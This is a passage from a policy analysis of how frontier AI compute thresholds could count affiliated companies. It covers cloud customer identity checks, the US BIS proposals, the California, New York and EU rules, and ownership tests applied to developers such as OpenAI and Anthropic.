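Technical measurements, such as power consumption and the traffic between machines, fall between these two extremes. They can help a provider tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. A customer could disguise its activity, but probably only by making its computation slower or more expensive. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model was running. They caution that real data centres are less controlled than experiments, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator. Providers normally cannot see a customer's code or data, so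 they can't confirm that two customers are working on the same model.

The size of a customer's cluster can also be a clue. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers check how fast a customer uses compute, as well as the total, to catch developers who train part of a model with one provider and then move to another. At the speeds in the European Commission's example, the group with three subsidiaries would need about 30,000 chips for 94 days. If it moved the whole job to a new provider each month, each provider would see 30,000 chips in use and could calculate that the customer was on course to pass 10^26 operations in under three months. If each subsidiary instead rented 10,000 chips from a different provider and all three ran at the same time, no provider would see such an unusually large cluster.

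### A small number of customers

Heim and colleagues argue that identity checks can be thorough because so few customers need them. They estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, assuming 34% utilisation. The Commission's figures for the same chip, with 50% utilisation, give about 26,000. On either estimate, a provider will have few customers of this size, most of them large companies. Egan and Heim point out that these customers have to negotiate their orders with a sales team rather than place them through a website, and the sales team may already check whether they can pay.

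Providers could therefore examine high-risk customers more closely, as banks do in what they call enhanced due diligence. This can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company or its owners. A $100,000 investigation would add at most 0.5% to the $20 million or more that each subsidiary in the example spends.

This is a good argument for checking the largest customers, but it gets weaker as the threshold for checks falls. To catch a group that has spread its purchases over thirteen companies, providers would have to check every customer that buys as much as one of those companies, including many that have nothing to do with frontier AI. It is hard to say how many such customers there are, because providers don't publish customer lists sorted by compute use.

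### The US proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published its proposed rule on customer checks in January 2024. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) gives the text of the rule and the reasoning behind it. BIS was acting on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 about foreign hackers who rent US servers and one from October 2023 about AI.

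The rule was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme. It covered every US company that rents out computing resources such as servers and storage, including resellers, and it had no minimum purchase, so even free trials counted. US providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers run the same kind of programme, although the rule did not treat US providers' foreign subsidiaries as providers.

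Providers would collect each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would collect the same details for beneficial owners, defined by the same test that Egan and Heim use. But they would have to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, so a provider could file the details of a US company with US owners without checking them.

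BIS left national identification numbers out of its minimum list because it decided, after reading public comments, that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and wasn't necessary to establish who someone was. The list also omits company registration numbers, LEIs and the names of parent companies. Two providers could follow the rule and still have only names and addresses to use in matching their customers.

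The checks would also have been brief. BIS estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to identify and verify a customer and keep the record. That may be enough to look up a company in a register, but hardly enough to trace its owners through several countries. A provider could check riskier customers more thoroughly, since the rule let it design its own procedures as long as they led to a "reasonable belief" about the customer's identity.

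A separate part of the rule would require a provider to tell the government when a foreign customer's purchase could allow the customer to train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The provider would have to identify the customer and state that the training run existed. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that this duty depended on the provider's "knowledge". This included an awareness that something was highly probable, so a provider couldn't escape the duty by deliberately not looking. BIS planned to define later which models counted, possibly with a compute threshold.

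i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a group that represents internet infrastructure companies, asked that providers be allowed to rely on what customers certify about their own models. This is a reasonable request, given that providers can't see the code. It would also mean that the government was getting the developer's own statement by way of the cloud company, with little independent checking in between.

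The comment period closed in April 2024, and no final rule is known to have appeared by October 2026. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require the AI reports. The identity checks rest mainly on the 2021 order, which he issued at the end of his first term, so BIS could probably still finish that part of the rule.

The cloud rule is still pending, according to *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by VOVE ID, which sells identity checks and so has an interest in promoting such rules. The post also reports that by January 2026 BIS had made customer checks a condition of some export licences for advanced AI chips, though this would reach only exporters that need a licence. In March 2026 BIS withdrew another rule from White House review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).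 That rule would have replaced parts of an earlier framework for exporting AI technology, so its withdrawal doesn't settle what will happen to the cloud proposal.

### Lessons from banking

Egan and Heim also looked at how customer checks had worked in banking. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Regulators did not enforce this requirement from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. The number of reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

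Customers who wanted to avoid a report responded by splitting their transactions among several accounts or days, so that each part stayed below $10,000. Egan and Heim credit the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 with making this splitting a crime, but Congress had already done so in 1986, the year after the Bank of Boston penalty. Compute customers would likewise have little reason to split purchases until someone enforces a threshold, so a lack of splitting in the early years of a scheme would be weak evidence that the scheme could handle it.

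Heim and colleagues think that splitting would be harder with compute than with cash. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above what the current generation needs, a developer would have to divide the next model among more than ten providers to keep each part below it, and few providers have enough chips. Spreading the work would also be less efficient.

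This is convincing for a model far above the threshold, but less so for one just above it. Someone with $12,000 in cash needs only two deposits to avoid a report. The group in the example is also 20% over its threshold and could stay below it by using only two providers. Splitting the work between accounts at one provider should be easier to catch, because the provider sees all the accounts. Egan and Heim expect that providers already look for customers who open several accounts to get around their terms of service.

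The penalty needs updating. A $500,000 fine was enough to change how banks behaved in 1985, but it is about 2% of what one subsidiary in the example would spend on compute. A provider might well risk it to keep the customer. Egan and Heim recommend substantial penalties for deliberate violations, rewards for employees who report them, and a power to order a provider to stop serving a customer. They also recognise that a regulator may struggle to notice when a provider's checks are poor, since the provider knows far more about its own business.

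Banking also shows how expensive checks can become. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The 2024 federal budget set aside another $229 million for FinCEN, with 350 staff. These figures cover far more than identity checks, and banks have to check ordinary people as well as large companies, so they are a poor basis for estimating the cost of checking a few dozen compute customers. They are still a reason not to extend the scheme to everyone.

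### Privacy and burden

BIS estimated that its rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies resell cloud services, so its estimate of affected firms ran from 25 to 1,837. Even the highest figure averages only about $93,000 per firm, though that could still be a lot for a small reseller. Egan and Heim's proposal would avoid much of this cost by checking only very large customers, who mostly buy from providers that can afford the work.

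Privacy is harder to deal with. Cloud companies promise their customers confidentiality, and some offer hardware designed to prevent even the provider from seeing customer data. Heim and colleagues reply that the basic checks require only identity records and chip-hours, not access to code or data. They add that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect people and put fewer limits on information about companies.

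That reply works for the company's details but not for those of its beneficial owners, who are people. Egan and Heim would have providers collect their birth dates and home addresses. A provider could reduce the risk by keeping the personal details and giving a regulator only the company's name, its parent and the amount of compute it bought. Heim and colleagues go further and suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would not be enough for compute accounting, because none of the three subsidiaries would give its own provider grounds for suspicion.

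Foreign customers may also worry about what the US government would do with the information. Heim and colleagues propose that US providers could report on customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments instead. This might well reassure a French or Japanese company, but it would make it harder to group subsidiaries under one developer, because a developer with subsidiaries in three countries would appear in the records of three governments.

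If only one country requires checks, customers can move to providers elsewhere. Egan and Heim think that the US could act first because its companies dominate the cloud market, but that it would need other countries to adopt similar rules in the long run. They suggest an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for banks' customer checks. Some commenters on the US plans argued that malicious customers are savvy enough to get past identity checks. Investigating a few large buyers thoroughly would help, though Heim and colleagues accept that evasion methods will keep changing and providers will have to keep up.

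Customer checks also help little when there is no outside customer. Google and Meta, for example, run their own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to the companies that supply their compute. Such a provider has little reason to report its own training run or its partner's. Heim and colleagues say that these companies should not escape the rules by calling their use internal, and they suggest protecting whistleblowers and having the regulator carry out direct inspections. But when a developer owns the compute, the basic information about who used it and for what has to come from the developer.

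## The case for making the developer count its affiliates

A developer already knows which companies belong to its group and which of their computing jobs went into each model. The law could therefore define "developer" to include the whole group and require one total from it. Regulators would not have to map the group first, and compute in the group's own data centres would count the same way as rented compute.

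A legal duty to count affiliates also makes it a violation for the developer to leave one out of the total. With a shared identifier, a missing parent record is a gap in the data that someone has to notice and fill. The drawback of the legal duty is that the regulator has to rely on the developer's own figures, at least until somebody checks them.

### One developer, several legal entities

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) give the fullest version of this idea in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They define a developer as the entity that undertakes the process of creating an AI model, and add that one developer can include several legal entities "in formal partnership". Without that addition, companies could formally collaborate on a model and each count only their own share of the compute. If the three subsidiaries in the earlier example worked in such a partnership,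 they would be a single developer with a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

The definition matters because Casper and colleagues want the developer to count all the compute it uses to develop the model, including work that a narrower method would leave out. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose makers reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger "teacher" model whose output was used to train V3, a common practice called distillation.

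A corporate group could produce the same effect by putting the teacher in a different company. Suppose one subsidiary trains a teacher with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a sister company uses that teacher to train a second model with 2 × 10^25. The sister company's own operations are far below California's threshold of 10^26. If the two companies are one developer and the teacher's operations count toward the second model, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

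Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out the compute behind open models and datasets that they obtain free from others, because that compute is often impossible to trace and anyone can use the results. But they suggest that a developer should still count the compute behind anything it released shortly before the project began, for instance within six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero. Because "developer" includes formal partners, the exception would also apply if one partner published a half-trained model for another to finish.

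### Itemised reports

Casper and colleagues also want each developer to produce an auditable, itemised report that explains how it reached its total and justifies every estimate and exemption. They compare this to the records that companies send to financial regulators. They don't ask for a list of the legal entities involved, but it would be a natural addition. For the group in the example, the central table might look like this:

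| Buyer | Supplier | Work | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subsidiary | Provider A | First half of the main training run | 4 × 10^25 |
| Second subsidiary | Provider B | Second half of the main training run | 4 × 10^25 |
| Third subsidiary | Provider C | Reinforcement learning | 4 × 10^25 |
| **Total** | | | **1.2 × 10^26** |

An auditor could compare each row with the provider's bill, which is hard for a customer to falsify. If the report also gave each buyer's LEI, the auditor could look up the parent's other recorded subsidiaries and ask whether any of them had bought compute for the same model. The auditor would then use LEIs to check the developer's answer instead of producing it, so gaps in the parent records would matter less. They would still matter somewhat, because an auditor who sees only the report can't tell that a row is missing.

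Developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical to get. Casper and colleagues have in mind cases such as a developer that sends queries to another company's closed model and can't see how much compute each answer took. An affiliate should rarely need this allowance, since the group can read its own logs. A regulator could sensibly accept estimates for outside suppliers and require records for companies in the group.

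They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because the price of an outside service is easy to audit even when the compute behind it is unknown. Price is less useful between affiliates, because a parent can tell one subsidiary to sell computing time to another for almost nothing. Tax authorities often see this problem with other goods and services. For purchases inside a group, chip-hours would be a better measure for the auditor to use.

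### Collaboration without a contract

The word "formal" leaves a gap inside corporate groups. A parent can direct its subsidiaries through the managers it appoints, so two sister companies can build a model together without signing anything with each other. Yet Casper and colleagues say in a footnote that their definition stops companies from splitting development through published models only if the companies have a contractual agreement to do so. A regulator would probably treat sister companies as partners anyway, but a law that explicitly included companies under common control would be safer.

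Companies with different owners could also cooperate through an informal understanding. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another continues the training with 4 × 10^25. A contract between them would make them one developer with a total of 1.2 × 10^26, but without one, the second company could treat the published model as a free resource and count only its own 4 × 10^25.

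This is hard to police because many companies that build on open models have no understanding with the models' developers, and the two situations look the same from outside. Casper and colleagues leave collaborative development to later standards, including crowdsourced projects and federated ones, where participants train on their own machines and combine the results. Casper and colleagues also raise the possibility of a special rule for developers who start from an open model that has already passed a threshold. That rule wouldn't help here, because the first company's model is below the threshold.

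### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law could avoid some of these questions by covering companies rather than models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the main trigger for frontier AI rules should be a characteristic of the business, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. US law already regulates banks and insurers largely this way, because their products change quickly and the risk depends on how the whole firm operates.

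Their main complaint is that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model announced in September 2024, could outperform many frontier models in maths and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models also improve with more computing time per answer, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that anyone counting compute has to answer, such as whether to include synthetic data, failed runs that had to restart, and experimental techniques that brought no benefit. States might answer these differently, so a model could cross the threshold in one state but not in another. The European Commission's guidelines have since settled some of these questions for the EU, which suggests that they are tedious but can be answered.

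Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an illustrative clause that would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a training threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a trigger to need fewer updates than one based on models, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their products.

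A trigger based on a corporate group's yearly compute would have a large advantage for compute accounting, because nobody would need project logs to tell whether the group had crossed the threshold. A threshold in dollars could also use the group's consolidated accounts, which cancel out payments between its companies. But those accounts don't normally show AI spending separately, so the group would still have to calculate it.

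Splitting is a problem here too. Three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each would all be below the $1 billion line, while the group spends $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that developers might try this, and reply that other areas of law already have ways to deal with it:

- **Veil piercing:** a court holds the owners responsible for a company's obligations when they have abused its separate legal status.
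- **Substantive consolidation:** a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies.
- **Integrated enterprise test:** labour law treats connected companies as one employer.
- **Common control tests:** banking regulators treat companies with the same controller as related.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think evasion would be easy to spot, because only five to ten US firms work at the frontier. This is fairly persuasive for a $1 billion threshold. But the first two remedies depend on a court intervening, usually after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator needs to know who is covered before a model is finished. A common control test written into the law would be much more useful. The sample clause doesn't have one and, read literally, would miss the three subsidiaries, even though Ball and Ramakrishnan say elsewhere that the target may be a closely related group of entities.

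Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the objection that dangerous models could come from developers well behind the frontier. Counting affiliates properly would do nothing about a small independent company that spends $50 million. They acknowledge that they have no very good answer for such companies, but argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules.

### The federal proposal of September 2024

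In September 2024 BIS, the US agency behind the cloud rule, proposed requiring US companies to report every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters they possessed. The cluster reports would have covered developers with their own data centres, whom customer checks largely miss. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

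The duty would have applied to companies formed under US law, including their foreign branches. A foreign subsidiary, unlike a branch, is a separate legal entity, so a group could have argued that the rule did not cover training by its foreign subsidiaries.

The proposal lost its basis when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI, and no final rule is known to have followed. States have since passed their own laws.

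### Affiliates in the California and New York laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws share the same compute and revenue thresholds now that New York's legislature has amended its act.

Under both laws, a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

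The word "affiliates" appears only in the revenue test in SB 53's definitions, as published on the legal database CounselStack. The compute test refers to what "the person" has used or intends to use, and the definitions don't specify who counts as a person. So California explicitly requires a developer to add up its group's revenue, but not its group's compute.

The revenue wording is still useful because, without it, a group could avoid the extra duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. It matters even more in New York because the penalties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers. But affiliates' revenue counts only after a company has met the compute test.

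How much this gap matters depends on how a group divides the work. If three subsidiaries buy the compute and one of them carries out the training, that one has arguably "used" all 1.2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 doesn't limit the count to compute that the developer bought itself, so splitting only the purchases probably wouldn't keep that subsidiary below the law's threshold.

Dividing the training between subsidiaries could work better. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and hands it to a sister company, which adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model seems to be a frontier model, since the law counts the original training run along with later modifications. Yet neither company has used more than 10^26 operations on its own. California could argue that the parent initiated the project and intended to use the full amount, or that the earlier compute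 counts toward the sister company's total once it takes over the model. Either argument would be reasonable, but the law doesn't explicitly state either rule.

A small amendment would fix this by making the compute test count what a developer "together with its affiliates" had used to train the model. The revenue test already uses that phrase. The amendment would need to keep the wording that limits the test to training a particular model, so that compute for a group's many small models was not added together.

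New York's RAISE Act may already require some affiliates to be counted together, because its definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Two subsidiaries that train a model in stages could be such a group, which would make them one frontier developer with one compute total. This definition may suit compute accounting better than an affiliate test, because it leaves out sister companies that had nothing to do with the model. It might also cover unrelated companies that cooperate without a contract. However, the state would have to prove that the companies were acting together, and the law doesn't say which member of the group should file the reports. Nobody has tested this reading, because the Act has not taken effect.

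An earlier version of the RAISE Act came closer to counting compute across a company. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it defined large developers as those that had spent over $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and over $100 million in total. The amended law replaced this with the revenue test. Revenue is easier to check against a company's accounts, but a well-funded laboratory can spend billions on compute while selling very little. That laboratory would be a large developer under the earlier version or Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, but it would be one under the amended law only if its affiliates brought in enough revenue.

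### New York's ownership statement

Of the two states, only New York requires an ownership statement. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. After that date, a large frontier developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

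The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives the required contents. A developer must provide its identity, every name it does business under, its main address, its offices in New York and three contacts. What it has to reveal about its owners depends on whether it or its ultimate parent is privately held or publicly traded:

| Company type | Owners to list |
|---|---|
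| Private or closely held | Everyone who beneficially owns at least 5%, plus people who held that much at any time in the past five years |
| Publicly traded | Everyone who beneficially owns at least 50% |

The 5% rule covers companies as well as people, and its threshold is far below the 25% in the federal proposal for checking cloud customers. If a cloud company owned 30% of a private AI laboratory, the laboratory would have to list it. If the laboratory then went public, it would no longer have to list the cloud company, even if the company's stake and influence stayed the same.

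A wholly owned subsidiary of a listed company would still have to name its parent, because the parent owns more than 50% of it. But the statement only has to identify who owns the developer, not which companies the developer owns or which others share its parent. The statute doesn't require an LEI or any other company number, or the amount of compute each company used.

Three extra fields would make the statement useful for compute accounting: the developer's LEI, its ultimate parent, and every affiliate that bought or supplied compute for a frontier model. DIGIT could ask for these without a new law, because the Act lets it set the form of the statement and require further information.

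Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model changes or the information changes materially. If a company follows these rules, its statement should be more up to date than its LEI record. A company that files false information faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it, or $365,000 a year. That is modest for a buyer that spends more than $20 million on compute, so the ban on operating without a current statement is probably the stronger threat. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register.

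Only large frontier developers have to file. A group that had divided its training so that no company passed the compute test could conclude that it had nothing to register, and DIGIT would have no ownership statement to help it question that conclusion. *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide in the National Law Review, advises companies to record their computing assumptions and their affiliates' revenue in a memo. It would be sensible to include the affiliates' compute too, though the law doesn't clearly require it.

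### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, so a similar test for affiliates is plausible, but neither The Paypers nor Infobae reports how the law treats affiliates or whether it requires an identifier or ownership statement. The Paypers says the law also requires independent audits of safety compliance. These could matter for compute accounting, but only if auditors have to check whether a developer has counted the right companies, and not only its safety procedures.

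The EU AI Act instead applies its 10^25 threshold to all the compute behind a model, regardless of which company bought it. The model's provider is responsible for complying. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. If a parent has three subsidiaries train a model and then releases it, the parent is the provider and must count the compute all three used. The parent must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

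The Commission's guidelines also cover looser arrangements. When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually its coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. In the earlier example of two unrelated companies, the second used half as much compute as the first, so it would become a provider whether or not they had a contract.

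This approach is the cleanest, because a company can't reduce the total by changing who buys the compute. But the Commission has little to check the total against, because the Act's rules for these models don't require a list of affiliates, an LEI or an ownership statement, and they use turnover only to set fines.

| Law | Do affiliates count towards revenue? | Do affiliates count towards compute? | Who declares them? | Identifier or ownership statement |
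|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, for the $500 million test | Not explicitly | The developer, with no list to file | Neither |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for the $500 million test | Not explicitly, but companies acting in concert may count as one | The developer, with no list to file | Ownership statement from large developers, but no identifier |
| EU AI Act | No revenue test | Yes, for work that went into the model | The provider, as part of its total | Neither |

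A broad definition also can't give a regulator power over every company it covers. A US subsidiary of a foreign parent may not know what its sister companies have bought, and the parent may refuse to tell it. The law could require the subsidiary to obtain a signed statement of the group's compute before it releases a model. That would at least give the parent a reason to cooperate, since the group could not sell the model in the US without the statement.

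## Which ties make companies one family

To add up a group's compute, a regulator needs a rule for which companies belong to the group. A wholly owned subsidiary clearly belongs and an unrelated customer doesn't, but much of the AI industry falls in between. Cloud companies hold large minority stakes in the developers they supply, founders can control several companies at once, and competitors rent each other's data centres. Accounting standards and existing laws offer four main tests, which can produce different results for the same companies.

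### Four tests

LEI records use accounting consolidation to identify a company's parent. A parent normally consolidates any company in which it has most of the votes, and it includes all of that company's figures even if it owns only 60% of the shares. An investor with influence but no control uses the equity method, which means it records its share of the company's profit or loss and leaves the company's revenue and assets out of its own accounts. Accountants usually presume influence from 20% of the votes upwards. According to lei.info, the committee behind the LEI thought any other definition would be too expensive for issuers to apply at first, but it left open the possibility of recording more kinds of relationship later. Investment funds generally don't consolidate the companies they invest in, so a fund could own 80% of a developer without being recorded as its parent in the LEI data.

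Under a control test, companies belong to one family if the same person or company can decide what they do. Control in law comes from formal rights, such as a majority of the votes or the power to appoint most of the board. Control in fact can exist without those rights. For example, an investor with 40% of the votes will win almost every vote if the rest are spread among thousands of small shareholders, because most of them never take part. EU merger rules cover both kinds of control. California and New York use control to define affiliates, but California's SB 53 doesn't define control, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether the 40% investor has it.

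A fixed-share test relies only on a percentage threshold. The US proposal for cloud customer checks uses 25% to identify beneficial owners, and New York's ownership statement uses 5% for private companies and 50% for public ones. US sanctions rules cover companies in which sanctioned owners together hold at least 50%. Such a test is quick to apply if everyone agrees what the percentage measures.

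The EU uses a more elaborate method to decide which companies count as small or medium-sized. To qualify, a company must have fewer than 250 staff and stay within limits on turnover or assets. It has to include figures from related companies, so that a large group can't claim help meant for small firms. If one company controls another, the two are "linked enterprises" and each adds all of the other's figures to its own. If one holds at least 25% of the other's capital or votes without controlling it, they are "partner enterprises" and each adds a share of the other's figures equal to the stake. A company with a 30% stake in a firm of 100 people would add 30 people to its own count, and the same arithmetic works for compute.

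### One developer, four totals

Suppose Developer D and three related companies all work on one model. D owns 60% of a subsidiary and 30% of a joint venture, and another company owns the other 70% of the joint venture and controls it. D's founder owns 70% of D and all of a separate firm. The table gives the compute each test would count, in units of 10^25 operations.

| Company | Compute used | Consolidation | Control | 25% share | EU method, D's own holdings only |
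|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% subsidiary | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 30% joint venture | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Founder's separate firm | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | **8** | **11** | **15** | **9.2** |
| **Above 10^26?** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

All the compute went into one model, so that model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations regardless of who owns the companies. But the test the regulator uses to group companies determines whether it sees a total above California's threshold.

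Consolidation leaves out the founder's firm because the shared owner is a person, and that omission alone keeps the total below 10^26. The control test includes the firm but leaves out the joint venture because someone else owns most of it.

The 25% test gives the right answer here, but only by luck. If D's stake in the joint venture were 24% instead of 30%, the test would leave out all of the joint venture's compute and the total would fall to 1.1 × 10^26, even though the companies had done the same work.

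The 9.2 figure comes from applying the EU percentages to D's own holdings. The full EU rules also treat two companies as linked if the same person controls both and they operate in the same or neighbouring markets. D and the founder's firm would probably qualify, which would bring the total to 1.22 × 10^26. A regulator that used the percentages without the rule on shared owners would therefore miss the model.

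A more basic problem with proportional counting is that it understates the compute the joint venture contributed to the model. D's 30% stake entitles it to 30% of the joint venture's profits, but the joint venture contributed all 4 × 10^25 of its operations to the model, and D would count only 1.2 × 10^25 of them. The method doesn't prevent double counting either. The majority owner would count the full 4 × 10^25 and D another 1.2 × 10^25, so their totals would include 5.2 × 10^25 operations from a company that used only 4 × 10^25.

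### Real ownership structures

The table lists several real cases from late 2026, including a rental contract between two competing developers. The last column gives the proportion of the related company's compute that the EU method would add to the developer's.

| Developer and related company | Tie | Consolidation | Control | 25% share | EU method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 24% stake | No | No | No, but yes a year earlier | None, but about 27% a year earlier |
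| Anthropic and Amazon | 14.7% stake, generally without votes | Probably not | No | No | None |
| Anthropic and Google | 13.7% stake, generally without votes | Probably not | No | No | None |
| Google DeepMind and Alphabet | Same group | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| xAI and SpaceX | Same group | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | Rental contract | No | No | No | None |

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27% after OpenAI restructured in October 2025 to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Under a test of 25% or more, a regulator would have added all of Microsoft's compute to OpenAI's in June and none of it in September. The EU method would have added a quarter of it in June and none in September. For a training run that lasted from June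 to September, the law would also have to specify the date on which the stake is measured.

Microsoft doesn't consolidate OpenAI. It accounted for its OpenAI investment using the equity method in the quarter to September 2025, according to the filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. In its results for the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) still referred to its "investments in OpenAI". The LEI data is therefore unlikely to list Microsoft as OpenAI's parent.

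The owner that controls a company may hold a smaller stake than another owner. Parameter's *Cloud revenue soars but OpenAI deal drags down share price* reports that OpenAI's restructuring left its nonprofit with a controlling stake in the business. OpenAI announced at the time that the nonprofit would appoint the board and hold about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft.

People still disagree about whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI before the restructuring. Infobae says Microsoft gave up control in October 2025, but Microsoft had already treated OpenAI as a company it didn't control in its accounts for the previous quarter. A regulator that grouped companies by control in fact would have had to settle that question before adding up any compute.

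### Votes and money at Anthropic

Anthropic's share structure separates ownership from control much more sharply. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company's filing for a stock-market listing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale.

An amended filing of 17 November 2026 projects that Amazon will own 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both will hold Class N shares, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) describes as having economic rights but generally no votes.

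A law that set a threshold of "25%" without further detail would be hard to apply to Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Amazon's 14.7% is its share of all Anthropic's stock, but it will also own 33.9% of the Class N shares. It holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.8% if they all converted into stock, though Amazon has chosen to keep a cap that limits how much stock it holds for now. The law would have to specify whether the percentage refers to capital, votes or one class of shares, and whether it includes stock that an investor doesn't yet own.

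Amazon and Google will together own 28.4%, but this isn't a good reason to treat them as one investor, because they compete in cloud computing and neither controls the other. A fixed-share test could reasonably combine the stakes of companies in one group, or of investors who have agreed to act together, but not those of two competitors that backed the same developer.

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a single share will give Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders, 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters at Anthropic. Another single share gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees, the power to elect and remove a majority of the board.

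Either right could normally amount to control, and under the EU method either is enough to make enterprises linked. Anthropic may therefore have two controllers under some definitions. This does not change its compute total unless one of them also controls another company that works on AI models, but a form that allows only one ultimate parent would not describe the arrangement very well.

The founders' arrangement also differs from the one in Developer D's example. Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, and Financial Express puts each founder's individual voting power after the listing at 1.6%. A separate AI firm owned by just one founder would probably not be under common control with Anthropic. The EU rules could link the two companies if the founders acted jointly in running both.

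While Anthropic is private, its ownership statement to New York would have to name both Amazon and Google. If Anthropic went public in November as planned, a statement filed afterwards could leave out both.

### Counting an investor's compute

Adding an investor's compute to a developer's can greatly overstate the developer's total. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a given set of chips. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the capacity of Google, an investor in Anthropic, at around 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, allowing for chips it had bought but not yet installed. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million.

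If Google owned 25% of Anthropic, a fixed-share test would raise Anthropic's chip count from 1.2 million to 5.2 million, and the EU method would raise it to 2.2 million. Neither increase would help a regulator estimate the size of Anthropic's models, because most of the added chips would be running Google's own products or serving its other cloud customers, and any that Anthropic rented from Google would be counted twice.

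Whether to add Anthropic's compute to Google's total also depends on what the regulator wants to know. Adding it might make sense for measuring how much frontier AI work Google funds, but it would not help determine whether Google DeepMind had trained a model above the threshold.

### Developers inside larger groups

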